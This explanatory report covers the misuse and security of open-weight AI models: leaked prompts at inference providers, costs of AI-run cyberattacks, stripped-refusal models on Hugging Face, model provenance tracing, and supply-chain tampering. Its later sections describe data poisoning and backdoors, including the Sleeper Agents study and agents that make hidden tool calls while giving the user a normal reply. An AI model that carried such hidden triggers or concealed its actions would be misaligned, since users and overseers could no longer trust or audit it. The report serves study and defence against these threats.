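Stored prompts can also be stolen. Over several months, researchers at the security company Dragos sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services, each containing a unique web address and fake login keys for an empty Amazon cloud account. When somebody tried a key, the researchers could tell which prompt it came from. Dragos concluded that intruders had breached at least three providers, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026). In November, OpenRouter removed three providers and withdrew "zero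 data retention" status from 125 endpoints, each of which is one provider's entry point for one model. That status means the provider doesn't routinely store prompts and answers after processing them.

Rašić attributes the leaks to providers breaking their promises rather than to break-ins, and calls the retention setting "sort of a wish, not a hard rule". OpenRouter's announcement leaves both explanations open, citing compromised data and providers that seemed to ignore their own policies. The true number of leaks may be higher, because the method misses anyone who copies prompts without trying the planted keys or addresses.

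If a provider keeps 90 days of prompts to catch abusers, a thief who breaks in can steal them. Deleting prompts promptly reduces that risk but doesn't remove it. Constantin (2026) points out in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* that a privacy setting doesn't help once an attacker is inside the provider's systems.

Some companies therefore sell private inference, in which prompts travel encrypted to a protected area of the provider's hardware and only code running there can read them. The hardware signs a certificate showing which code is running, and customers can check it before they send anything. If this works, the provider's staff can't read and review flagged conversations as they usually would. A classifier could still run inside the protected area and refuse requests, if customers accept it as part of the code they check.

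The protection offered by private inference has not always worked. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) reports that the provider Phala ran its breached server in a developer mode that bypassed the protection, and that attackers exploited a flaw in the code of another provider, NEAR AI, in early November. Private inference providers carry at most 0.5% of the roughly 25 trillion tokens OpenRouter processes each day. But OpenAI said in November that it was testing private inference, so the conflict between privacy and monitoring could soon affect far more people.

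### How much memory a model needs

Running a model on one's own machines avoids all of these observers. The main obstacle is memory, because the weights have to fit into it for the model to run at a useful speed. The calculation is short:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter / 8

Models commonly store each parameter in 16 bits. Rounding parameters to 8 or 4 bits saves memory but usually reduces quality somewhat. The small model in the table is Mistral Small 3.2, which *Reading Too Much into Context* (2026) ran at 16 bits on in-house hardware.

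| Model | Parameters | At 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | 1,506 GB | 753 GB | 377 GB |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 24 billion | 48 GB | 24 GB | 12 GB |

Nvidia's H200, a data-centre chip, has 141 GB of memory, so GLM-5.3 needs at least eleven H200s at 16 bits per parameter, six at 8 bits or three at 4 bits, plus some extra memory for the text it is processing. GLM-5.3 uses only 40 billion parameters at a time, which reduces computation but not memory, because the next token may need different parameters and so all of them have to stay loaded.

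Someone willing to wait can use less hardware. A workstation with 512 GB of ordinary memory can hold the 4-bit version. For each token, it must read about 40 billion parameters × 4 bits / 8 bits per byte = 20 GB. If the memory delivers 100 GB a second, the model writes at most five tokens a second, and a million tokens take more than two days. That is tolerable for writing scam emails but far too slow for an agent that has to try thousands of things on a network.

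A server with eight H200 chips costs hundreds of thousands of dollars to buy. At the four dollars per chip-hour assumed earlier for fine-tuning, renting one costs 32 dollars an hour, or 768 dollars a day. A determined group can therefore still get the hardware to run the largest open models, but the purchase price pushes most people who want to run them at full speed towards a cloud company or an inference provider, where they need an account.

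### What a simulated cyberattack costs

AISI published some of the few figures on what attacks cost to run. It tested models on a simulated corporate network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each run could use up to 100 million tokens. At the developers' advertised prices, a run cost about $85 with Anthropic's closed models Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

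At those prices, the cost of tokens will deter almost nobody. A thousand runs cost $1,190 with V4-Pro, compared with $85,000 for the Claude models. But the cheaper models got less far in their attempts. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not the best closed model of its time. GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. The network also had no defenders who might have noticed the intruder.

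AISI made a fairer comparison on a separate set of shorter tasks, counting only those that both models in a pair solved every time. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. V4-Pro cost $0.28 and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much for the same result, rather than the 71 times that the price per run suggests. Tasks that two models always solve are probably easier, so we can learn little from these figures about the price of a difficult attack.

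These prices are also for the developers' hosted services, where the company can see the prompts. AISI notes that it ran the open models elsewhere and that real computing costs may vary. An attacker who wants privacy has to pay for a whole server. At $32 an hour, $46 rents the eight-chip server for less than an hour and a half, and $1.19 for just over two minutes. Providers can charge so little because they share each server among many customers. An attacker who runs one attack at a time pays for a lot of idle capacity, but a group that keeps the server busy with many at once can considerably reduce the cost per attack.

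The prices also exclude the attacker's labour and skill. According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, a consultant at the security company GuidePoint told reporters in June 2026 that many of the AI-written exploits and malware then in circulation were not very good. He thought criminals were not yet skilled enough with the models to do what they wanted.

### Identification rules for cloud customers

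Governments could require cloud companies to find out who rents their servers, including anyone who rents one to run an open model. Banks already follow such "know your customer" (KYC) rules. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed similar rules for American cloud companies and their resellers. The rules would have required these companies to verify foreign customers and collect their names, addresses, payment details, telephone numbers and internet addresses, along with the identity of anyone who owned at least 25% of a customer, according to Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*.

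The department does not appear to have finalized the proposal. According to Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence*, the proposal carried out two presidential orders, one on malicious cyber activity and one on AI. President Trump has revoked the AI order. Lawfare warned that the rules could raise concerns about privacy and the reach of American law into other countries.

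A different rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, requires a licence for advanced chips going to data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that issued the rule, says the aim is to stop people from getting around export restrictions by using chips remotely in third countries. To comply, a data centre has to know where its largest customers are based, so in practice the rule requires some identification.

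The BIS rule on remote GPU access does not reach a customer who needs only one server. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, an official measure of chip speed. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 of them. An eight-chip server large enough to run GLM-5.3 is about 1% of that. The rule also depends on where a company has its headquarters, and a fraudster in a country that isn't on the list can rent as much as they like.

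Proposals that measure total computation have the same weakness. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud companies calculate each customer's use by multiplying the chips' peak speed, the share of that speed used, the time in seconds and the number of chips. An H200 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Eight of them running for a day at 40% of peak speed perform 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 86,400 × 8, or about 2.8 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly 1/36,000 of the 10²⁵ training operations above which the EU presumes a model poses systemic risk. A limit low enough to catch misuse on a single server would therefore cover a great many ordinary businesses. Customers can also divide their work among several cloud companies, so the companies would have to share customer information.

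Identifying customers would still help investigators after an attack, if they could trace it to a rented server and the customer had not used a stolen identity. This is the main benefit such rules could offer against small-scale misuse, though it is more modest than stopping the attack.

Lawfare reports that the Trump administration was considering an order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. This could lead careful American hosts to stop offering some of the most capable open models. Their customers could then turn to foreign hosts or rented chips, where American authorities would probably see less of what they do.

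### A model on a laptop

At 4 bits per weight, Mistral Small 3.2 needs 12 GB for its weights, which fit on a laptop with 24 or 32 GB of memory. The owner downloads the files once and can then disconnect from the internet. No company can close the user's account or search a log of what they do with the model, and the electricity bill barely changes. The hub may have a record of the download, but it looks like any other download. A security executive, speaking about GLM-5.2, told Axios that attackers who run a model locally can operate "with zero visibility to any provider or defender". That description fits a laptop model even better, because its user doesn't need to rent anything.

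Many image generators run on home computers. Casper (2025) says in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* that people who produce child sexual abuse images favour open models because the models work offline on their own devices, where there are few opportunities for moderation.

Language models that fit on an ordinary laptop are much less capable than GLM-5.3. They can draft a convincing scam email, but they are less suited to breaking into a company's network over hundreds of steps. For now, the misuse that is hardest to observe is therefore mostly the kind that requires less capability. That could change as small models improve and laptops get more memory. The most expensive laptops already have 128 GB, enough for a model with about 200 billion parameters at 4 bits per parameter.

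Observing such use would require monitoring software on people's own computers, which raises a stronger privacy objection than anything a provider does on its servers. According to the UK AI Security Institute, a content filter published with the model can at least guard against accidents and unsophisticated users.

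## Sharing modified models and tracing their origin

Many people who run a model without refusals on their own computer downloaded a copy that somebody else had already modified. The developer of one removal tool told the Financial Times that people had used it to make more than 3,500 modified models since its release in 2025, and that these had been downloaded 13 million times, or about 3,700 times per model (Irish Times, *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, 2026). He has an interest in quoting large numbers, and one person can download many models. But even at a hundred downloads per person, 130,000 people would have skipped the modification stage.

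### How one shared copy changes the chain

Once one skilled person shares a modified model, others can use it without doing the modification themselves. A model's safeguards therefore have to withstand the most skilled person who is willing to share a copy. There may also be very little time to react. The same tool developer said he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

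Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people want to misuse a particular model and 50 of them know how to remove its refusals. If nobody shares a modified copy, only those 50 get past the modification stage. If one of them uploads a copy to a well-known hub, all 1,000 can. Suppose the hub then takes the copy down, and 600 of the 950 unskilled people give up when they don't find it there. That leaves 400 who get through, so the takedown has stopped 600 people even though the file is still in circulation elsewhere. The actual effect of a takedown depends on how many people give up, which nobody seems to have measured.

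### Making, hosting, promoting and using

Arguments about modified models often run together four acts that different people may carry out.

| Act | Who does it | Who can interfere |
|---|---|---|
| Making the copy | Anyone with the weights and enough skill | The original developer, but only before release |
| Hosting it | A hub, or people who share files directly | The hub, by removing files or closing accounts |
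| Promoting it | The uploader, forums, a hub's search and rankings | The hub and the forums |
| Using it | Anyone who downloads it or buys access to it | An inference provider, if there is one |

A security researcher may make such a copy, test it and delete it. A hub may host one without its staff knowing. Some users never handle the files. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) studies criminal services whose operators build on uncensored models. The customer of such a service is three steps away from the person who removed the safeguards.

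A rule against promotion is the easiest to enforce because a moderator only has to read the model's page, but an uploader can easily comply by rewriting the page without changing the file. A rule against hosting applies to the file itself, so the hub needs a way to recognise that file.

### Hugging Face's rules and what it removes

The number of openly labelled copies on Hugging Face has grown quickly. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) counted over 6,000 in May 2026, compared with about 600 in 2024. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an article for the news site Transformer, reported more than 6,500 by July. Both counts rely on labels that uploaders choose, so they miss modified models that aren't labelled. They also probably count some models several times, because people upload the same model in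 several compressed versions. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) took a wider sample, scraping 8,608 repositories (a repository is one model's page and files) to study how people alter and redistribute open models.

Hugging Face's content policy, as archived by ConductAtlas, restricts content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices", along with content that attempts to generate malicious code. The company can remove the files or suspend the account, and ConductAtlas notes that an uploader who disagrees can complain or go to a certified dispute body. Uploaders must take steps beforehand to reduce the risk that a model could produce child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material, but the archived summary mentions no such duty for cyberattacks.

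Whether the rule covers a model without refusals depends mostly on the word "designed". Such a model will help with an attack, but also with a chemistry lesson or a violent novel. Stokel-Walker writes that stripping a model's safeguards doesn't necessarily mean that somebody designed it for hacking. The company could still act, since it reserves the right to moderate content outside its listed categories, but ConductAtlas observes that the clause sets no criteria for doing so.

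Hugging Face may remove modified models because of their stated purpose, but it was not doing so consistently in November 2026. In early October, it took down one modified version of GLM-5.3 whose uploader had advertised it for offensive cyber operations. Stokel-Walker found that other models from the same uploader, described only as unrestricted, stayed up. One required users to accept conditions on a form, and its uploader claimed that it refused just 7.5% of harmful requests. But Stokel-Walker also found models from other uploaders who openly advertised them for offensive security work. The creators of one claimed to have tested it by generating working malware.

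Stokel-Walker asked why the company had removed one model and not the others, and got no answer. Hugging Face's earlier *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) comes closest to an explanation. In it, the company wrote that models are harder to moderate than static content because foreseeing their harms takes in-depth analysis, and that it preferred users and uploaders to settle conflicts between themselves and would intervene "only when necessary". That approach works for a quarrel over credit or a badly documented dataset, but it works poorly when the uploader and downloaders are happy with the model and the people it might harm have never heard of it.

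Removals often follow outside complaints. After Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* listed image models that imitated real people, Hugging Face removed some of them but left others up and did not ban the main uploaders. A year later, a European watchdog tested nine leading image tools on the site and found that seven would undress a woman in response to a plain prompt (Stan, 2026, *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*). Image generators raise different questions from language models, but Hugging Face moderates both under the same policy.

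*Consiglieres in the Shadow* calls large-scale testing of the models on Hugging Face infeasible. In June 2024 the site had about 700,000 language models, and each took at least ten minutes to install, so one machine would need more than 13 years just to install them. That rules out such testing for a university group, but Hugging Face has more computers and could start with new uploads. Casper and colleagues put these at potentially thousands a day. At 2,000 a day and ten minutes each, 14 machines running around the clock could install them all. The true cost would be well above that, because the largest models need far more expensive machines and the tests themselves take time. A company like Hugging Face could still consider it, especially after its purchase by the chipmaker Nvidia.

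### Whether a hub should host them

Researchers have a good reason to want models without refusals. They can't find out how much dangerous help a model could give until its refusals are switched off, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. A shared copy also lets several groups study the same file and check each other's results. The tool developer says that legitimate research accounts for most of the demand (何, 2026, *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*), but he has no obvious way to know this for 13 million downloads.

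The defensive argument rests on the breach at Hugging Face, where the guardrails on American models hindered the investigation and the security team used GLM-5.2 instead. Fortune (2026) reports that the attacker was an autonomous AI agent that carried out tens of thousands of actions. *Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026) explains that analysing such an attack means submitting large amounts of real attack material to a model.

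This is strong evidence that safeguards can refuse defenders when they urgently need help. It is weaker evidence for hosting stripped models, because neither account suggests that the team used one. The ordinary release of GLM-5.2 was apparently permissive enough. The incident therefore supports keeping a capable open model ready on one's own servers, as Boudier recommends. Defenders who write exploits may face more refusals than that team did, and a modified copy could help them. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey who is critical of free distribution, accepts that such models help professionals investigate vulnerabilities.

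Woodward objects to the scale of the sharing. He concedes that determined criminals can remove safeguards themselves, but says a public hub offers the modified models to everybody and calls it "a natural magnet for the bad guys". George Kurtz, who runs the security company CrowdStrike and profits from concern about attacks, called the models "certainly problematic". Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, argues that the benefits don't outweigh the risks, partly because nobody can control a model once it is released.

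Andrew Arditi, whose 2024 research helped explain how refusal works inside a model, told Stokel-Walker that he felt torn. He would like something between a model that only its developer controls and one with nearly every restriction removed, so that people could study and customise models.

A hub could also keep stripped models and restrict who gets them. A university group or a security company can usually identify itself and wait a day for approval, so the research and defence arguments support gated access much better than anonymous downloads. Gating burdens hobbyists and people who have good reasons to stay anonymous, and a dishonest applicant can leak the files, as someone did with LLaMA. But a leaked copy would reach fewer casual users than one on the first page of search results. If visitors only have to tick a box and nobody reviews the requests, the gate does little more than record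 account names.

### How investigators identify a model's ancestry

A hub that removes a model has to recognise it if someone uploads it again under a different name. Researchers measuring how far a model has spread also need to recognise renamed copies. Digital signatures don't solve this problem because they prove that a file is a developer's genuine release, and someone uploading a stripped copy has no reason to prove that.

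The simplest tool is a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file. Identical files always produce the same hash, and in practice different files never do. A hub can keep a list of the hashes of removed models and check every upload against it with very little computation. But changing a single weight produces a completely different hash, so this works only for exact copies.

A watermark is a mark that the developer adds on purpose. Some developers change the software that picks each word so that the model's text carries a watermark, but anyone running the model can switch that change off. Watermarks in the weights are more durable. The developer can train the model to give a distinctive answer to a secret question, and investigators can check for this watermark by asking the question, even if they don't have the model's files. The developer can also add a faint pattern of noise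 across the weights, which investigators can check only if they have both the files and the secret pattern.

A faint pattern can be surprisingly easy to detect. Suppose the developer changes each of n weights by a small amount ε, up or down according to a secret list. An investigator takes the suspect model, multiplies each weight by +1 or −1 as the list directs, and adds up the results. In an unmarked model the positive and negative terms mostly cancel, leaving a random total whose typical size is σ√n, where σ is the typical size of one weight. In a marked model every weight also contributes ε, which adds εn. The strength of the signal is the ratio of the two:

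z = εn / (σ√n) = ε√n / σ

If ε is a thousandth of σ and the pattern covers 100 million weights, then z = 0.001 × 10,000 = 10. An unmarked model would practically never score that high by chance. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights independently of the secret list, so it barely moves the total.

This arithmetic helps explain why Casper and colleagues find some noise signatures considerably robust, though they still describe them as vulnerable to sophisticated combinations of changes. Watermarks meant to show up in a model's outputs are less robust, and can become undetectable after routine steps such as compression, fine-tuning or merging. There is no standard test for comparing them. A developer must also have added the mark before release. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports of ten of the most downloaded language model families of 2025 and found no mention of watermarks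 or any other provenance method. Some developers may use them without saying so, but outsiders can't check for a mark without knowing its secret.

Investigators can compare models' weights without any preparation by the developer. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, so a modified copy remains far closer to its parent than to any unrelated model. Investigators need the files of both models, and the simplest comparisons also require both to have the same structure. Casper and colleagues cite work that reconstructed models' family trees from weights alone. Closeness alone doesn't show which of two models is the parent, so investigators also need other evidence, such as upload dates.

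Statistical tests of independence assess whether two models are too similar for the resemblance to be a coincidence. They rely on the fact that the units within a layer of a neural network have no natural order. If someone renumbered the units and moved their connections along with them, the network would behave the same way. So when two developers train networks separately, each from its own random starting point, unit 17 in one network is no more likely to resemble unit 17 in the other than unit 803. If the units do match number by number, the networks very probably share an ancestor.

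In a basic version of the test, a program measures how well the two models match, then shuffles the numbering of one model many times and measures again. With m shuffles, of which b match at least as well as the real numbering, the probability of such a good match between independent models is estimated as

p = (b + 1) / (m + 1)

If none of 999 shuffles produces as good a match, p is 1/1,000. A high p doesn't prove independence, because later changes may have weakened the match.

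A single test takes little compute, but false matches accumulate over many tests. Comparing every pair among 8,608 repositories takes 8,608 × 8,607 / 2, or about 37 million tests. If all the models were unrelated and investigators treated p = 1/1,000 as proof, they would expect about 37,000 false matches. They can demand much stronger evidence, which in this version of the test requires more shuffles, or run fewer comparisons. A hub that wants to enforce its own removals needs to compare new uploads only with the models it has removed and a list of well-known base models. Casper and colleagues consider mapping a whole platform intractable with the methods and infrastructure available when they wrote.

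None of these methods shows whether a model refuses harmful requests. A hospital's adaptation of GLM-5.3 and a version with its refusals removed for hacking would both match GLM-5.3 as their parent. The hub still has to prompt the model and check its answers, or match it to a specific copy the hub has already examined.

### A renamed copy, a merged model and a model trained on another's answers

Three cases show where the methods work and where they fail.

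| Method | Renamed copy | Merged model | Model trained on another's outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash | Certain match if the files are unchanged | No match | No match |
| Watermark in the weights | Found, if the developer added one | Weakened, perhaps still detectable | A noise pattern does not carry over; a trained behaviour might |
| Comparison of weights | Very close match | Partial match with each parent | No match with the model that wrote the outputs |
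| Independence test | Clear evidence of shared ancestry | Often evidence of shared ancestry, but not of who contributed what | Usually no evidence |

A renamed copy of a model is easy to trace. If the uploader changed only the name and description, the weight files still have the same hashes as the originals. If they also compressed the model, every file is different and the hashes no longer match, but the rounded weights remain close to the original weights, so comparing the two will normally reveal the copy.

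A merged model combines the weights of two or more models, for instance by averaging them. In the watermark example, averaging a marked model equally with a closely related unmarked one halves ε, so z falls from 10 to 5. A score that high would occur by chance only about once in 3.5 million tests, so the mark is still good evidence. If the merge included several models, or the original mark were fainter, the mark would soon be impossible to distinguish from chance.

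A positive test for shared ancestry is hard to interpret when a model has been merged. The models people merge often descend from the same base model, so the test will also be positive for many harmless models built on that base. Casper and colleagues say that existing methods mostly assume a single line of descent and don't address merged models, which are becoming more common, and that working out how much each parent contributed requires other techniques. A hub that banned a particular stripped model would have to decide whether a merge containing a third of it breaks the rule, and it might not currently be able to measure that share.

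Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate the answers of another, the teacher, without copying the teacher's weights. In January 2025 DeepSeek published several small models made by training versions of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama on answers from its R1 model. Comparing weights would correctly trace these models to Qwen and Llama but miss R1. DeepSeek disclosed R1's role, but if somebody distilled a stripped model in secret, investigators would have only the student's behaviour as evidence.

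Similar behaviour is ambiguous evidence of shared ancestry, since two models may give similar answers because they learned from the same websites. Casper and colleagues mention a newer method that infers ancestry from a model's responses alone and might eventually help with such cases. They also warn that tracing models whose origin has been deliberately hidden would require more robust methods than those they reviewed. They give no error rates for any of the methods, so a hub that used one to remove models automatically would have to guess how many innocent uploaders it would affect.

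### What identification can and cannot do

Even crude identification, without watermarks or statistical tests, can help with takedowns. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, changed its policy and deleted at least 50,000 models that imitated real people. University of Zurich researchers Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic kept a list of the deleted models. A reporter for 404 Media used it to find about 5,000 of them on Hugging Face, where users had re-uploaded them. Without the list, the re-uploads would have been much harder to notice. If hubs shared lists of hashes, they could catch unchanged copies like these on the day users uploaded them.

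Researchers can use model ancestry to measure how soon stripped versions of a new model appear and how many later models descend from them, which download counters don't show. If somebody finds a serious flaw in a base model, a family tree shows which other models probably inherited it and whom to warn. Developers could also use the tree to enforce a licence term, such as Z.ai's security review for large companies, against a company that has renamed the model it sells.

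All of this concerns files that someone can see, but members of a private archive can exchange copies out of public view. A December 2026 post on the Korean PyTorch users' forum describes a members-only archive whose users keep copies of open models on their own machines and share them directly, with extra credit for sharing a model that only one member still has. On 30 November its catalogue had 33 entries, 23 of which were models without refusals. The archive is small, and so far it has not preserved any model that was at risk of being lost. The 30 Hugging Face repositories it copied from were all still online on 1 December, and none were gated. The hashes of all 33 entries matched the originals, so Hugging Face could recognise any of these files if a member uploaded it again. However, deleting its own copies would not stop members from running theirs.

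## Tampering with models that other people download

A hospital that installs an open-weight model usually assumes that nobody has tampered with it, unlike someone who seeks out a model with its refusals removed. In the compromise chain, an attacker exploits that assumption. Many people in several countries often handle an open model before it is installed. Casper and colleagues argue that this makes it easier for a single actor to add harmful behaviour, such as a backdoor, and harder to work out who is responsible.

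### Four points of compromise

An attacker can poison the training data by placing documents where a developer will collect them, so that the model learns behaviour the developer didn't intend. They can fine-tune a backdoor into finished weights and pass the result off as an ordinary copy. They can also hide harmful code in a model file. This code attacks the computer that opens the file and may leave the model's answers unchanged. Or they can take over something the victim trusts, such as a publisher's account, the hub, or a software library for training and running models.

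| Point of compromise | What the victim would notice | What can catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data | Nothing, until the trigger appears | Filtering before training; a search of the finished model for backdoors |
| Backdoor added to finished weights | Nothing, until the trigger appears | The original developer's signature or checksum; a search for backdoors |
| Harmful code in a model file | Often nothing; perhaps odd network connections, or stolen passwords in use weeks later | Data-only file formats; malware scanning; isolated testing |
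| Compromised account, hub or library | An update that looks normal | Pinned versions; signatures made with a key the attacker lacks; isolated testing |

Even when the trigger appears, the victim may see nothing unusual. *SilentCall* (2026) studies backdoors in agents, which are models that can operate other software through "tool calls". When the backdoor is active, the agent makes a hidden tool call but gives the user the same reply as before. To detect this, the operator would have to examine the record of tool calls, not just the conversation.

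### Model files that run programs

For years, Python programmers saved models in a format called pickle, which can hold instructions as well as data. A computer that opens a pickle file carries out those instructions, so a malicious file can do damage before anyone uses the model. Hugging Face developed a data-only alternative, safetensors, which holds the weights and a short description of how they are arranged. Opening a safetensors file doesn't run code from it, barring a bug in the program that reads it. Since early 2025, PyTorch, the most widely used library for building neural networks, has also by default restricted what pickle files can do.

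A data-only format does not protect against a backdoor in the weights, because a backdoor consists of the same kind of numbers as the rest of the model. Many downloads also include scripts, which can run code regardless of the format of the weights.

MEXC (2026), a cryptocurrency exchange with a news section, reported that a fake OpenAI repository reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list in May 2026 and recorded about 244,000 downloads before its removal. The repository delivered a program that stole browser data, cryptocurrency wallets and developers' passwords from Windows computers. Download counts are easy to inflate, so the number of victims may be much smaller. The simplest defence would have been to follow the link to the real page from OpenAI's own website.

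### What each check proves

| Check | What a pass shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Data-only file format | Opening the weights runs no code | Backdoors in the weights; code elsewhere in the download |
| Malware scan | The scanner recognised nothing harmful | New or well-hidden malware; backdoors in the weights |
| Checksum | The file is identical to the one somebody recorded | Whether that file was safe |
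| Publisher's signature | The holder of the publisher's key signed this exact file | Whether the model behaves well; whether somebody stole the key |
| Pinned version | The software will not move to a newer release by itself | Whether the chosen release was clean |
| Isolated test | Nothing harmful happened during the test | What happens later, or when the trigger appears |
| Signed training record | The signer states which data and code produced the weights | Whether the statement is true; whether the data were clean |

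A checksum is a file's hash, which the publisher posts so that downloaders can compare it with the hash of their own copy. The comparison reliably reveals whether the file was damaged or replaced in transit. But an attacker who controls the download page can replace both the file and the checksum, so the comparison only catches this attack if the checksum comes from somewhere the attacker could not change.

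Signatures avoid this problem. The publisher signs the file's hash with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature against the file. An attacker who takes over the hub can swap the file but can't produce a valid signature for the new one. However, the signature will still be valid if, before signing, the developer unknowingly backdoored the model by training on poisoned data or deliberately sabotaged it.

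A signed training record lists the datasets and code that a developer used, usually by their hashes. Software projects publish similar records for their releases. The record for torchmetrics, a library for measuring how well models perform, links a release to the exact version of its source code and to the automated run that built it. A programmer can read that source code, but nobody can read the trillions of words used to train a language model. The hash of a dataset also doesn't reveal whether it contains a few hundred poisoned documents.

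Training records are more useful after somebody has found the poisoned documents, because users can then look up which models were trained on them. Users also have to trust whoever signed the record, because checking it independently would mean repeating the training, which is affordable for a small fine-tune but not for pretraining a large model.

An organisation can test a model in isolation by running it on a machine with no valuable passwords and no internet access, and recording what the software tries to do. An unexplained attempt to connect to an unknown server is strong evidence of harmful code. Finding nothing suspicious is much weaker evidence that the code is safe, since harmful code may be set to act later.

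### How few poisoned documents are enough

The best-known demonstration of a planted behaviour in a language model is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained models to behave helpfully in evaluations but harmfully when given an innocent-looking cue, such as the current year in the prompt, as *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) recounts. Ordinary safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour, and larger models were more likely to keep it.

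Hubinger and colleagues showed that a backdoor can survive safety training. They planted it on purpose in models they fully controlled, so their study does not show how easily an outsider could plant one through the public web.

Souly, Rando and colleagues, mainly at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, studied attacks by outsiders in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data. If that share were 0.1%, an attacker would need to plant 260 million tokens of text to poison a model trained on 260 billion. The assumption also implies that attacks get harder as models grow.

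Souly and colleagues fixed the number of poisoned documents instead. They trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, each on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount of text, making eight combinations of model size and data. They tested each combination with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, training three models per setting from different random starting points, for a total of 72 models.

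The planted behaviour was harmless, as the model was only meant to write gibberish when the trigger appeared. The researchers measured this with perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict. A rise of 50 meant noticeably degraded text, and the successfully poisoned models went above 200. The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100.

For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of its training data, roughly one six-hundredth of what the 0.1% assumption implies. The number of documents also mattered more than the percentage when the team fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with harmful requests if a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference.

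A developer therefore can't rely on the size of a training set to dilute poison. Filtering helps, but an attacker can offset it by planting proportionally more documents. If a filter catches 90% of them, the attacker has to plant 2,500 to leave 250 in place.

Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives the fine-tuning that turns a base model into an assistant, and they call earlier findings on this inconclusive. In another of their experiments, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German. Producing gibberish is also easy to learn, and a more elaborate behaviour, such as sabotaging code in one company's projects, might take more documents. Their largest model had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than GLM-5.3's 753 billion. The finding that 250 documents suffice is solid for the models they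 trained, but extending it to an assistant that people download is still a guess.

### Searching a finished model for a backdoor

Finding a trigger by trial and error is infeasible. A small model's vocabulary may contain 49,152 tokens, which gives 49,152³, or about 119 trillion, possible three-token triggers. Researchers have to look instead for traces that the trigger leaves in the model.

In February, Microsoft (2026) published one of the strongest detection methods, a scanner for open-weight models. It relies on the fact that models tend to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor. The scanner gets the model to reproduce memorised text, then checks whether any phrase in that text affects the model's internal activity the way triggers typically do. It requires no advance knowledge of the trigger or the harmful behaviour, and it doesn't retrain the model.

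*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 poisoned models (88%) when the backdoor always produced the same output, with no false alarms on 13 clean models. On a harder task, in which the backdoor made models write insecure code in varying forms, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most of the six models. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters.

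These are good results, but 13 clean models is a small sample. A scanner with a true false-alarm rate of 20% would have about a 5.5% chance of passing all 13 (0.8¹³ = 0.055). The false-alarm rate matters to a hub because nearly all uploads are presumably free of backdoors. At 2,000 uploads a day, a 1% rate would give staff about 20 clean models to investigate daily. A hospital that scans three candidate models before choosing one can tolerate a much higher rate.

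Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, takes a different approach and never runs the suspect model, which is safer if the model might do something harmful. The method needs the base model that the suspect came from and at least five clean fine-tuned versions of the same base. For each token in the vocabulary, it measures how strongly fine-tuning changed the early layers' handling of that token. Much of this change occurs in any fine-tune, so the method converts it to a standard score:

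z = (change in the suspect − average change in the clean models) / standard deviation in the clean models

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one token has a change of 5.0 in the suspect model, while clean models average 4.8 with a standard deviation of 0.4. This gives the token an unremarkable z-score of 0.5. Another token has a change of only 2.0, but clean models average 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.2, so its z-score is 6. The method selects the token with the highest z-score as the one most likely to be part of the trigger.

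That best guess was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors, tested on two models with about 360 million parameters each. After Khilar corrected for differences in how much each fine-tune changed the weights overall, none of the six clean models set off a false alarm. Two had done so without the correction.

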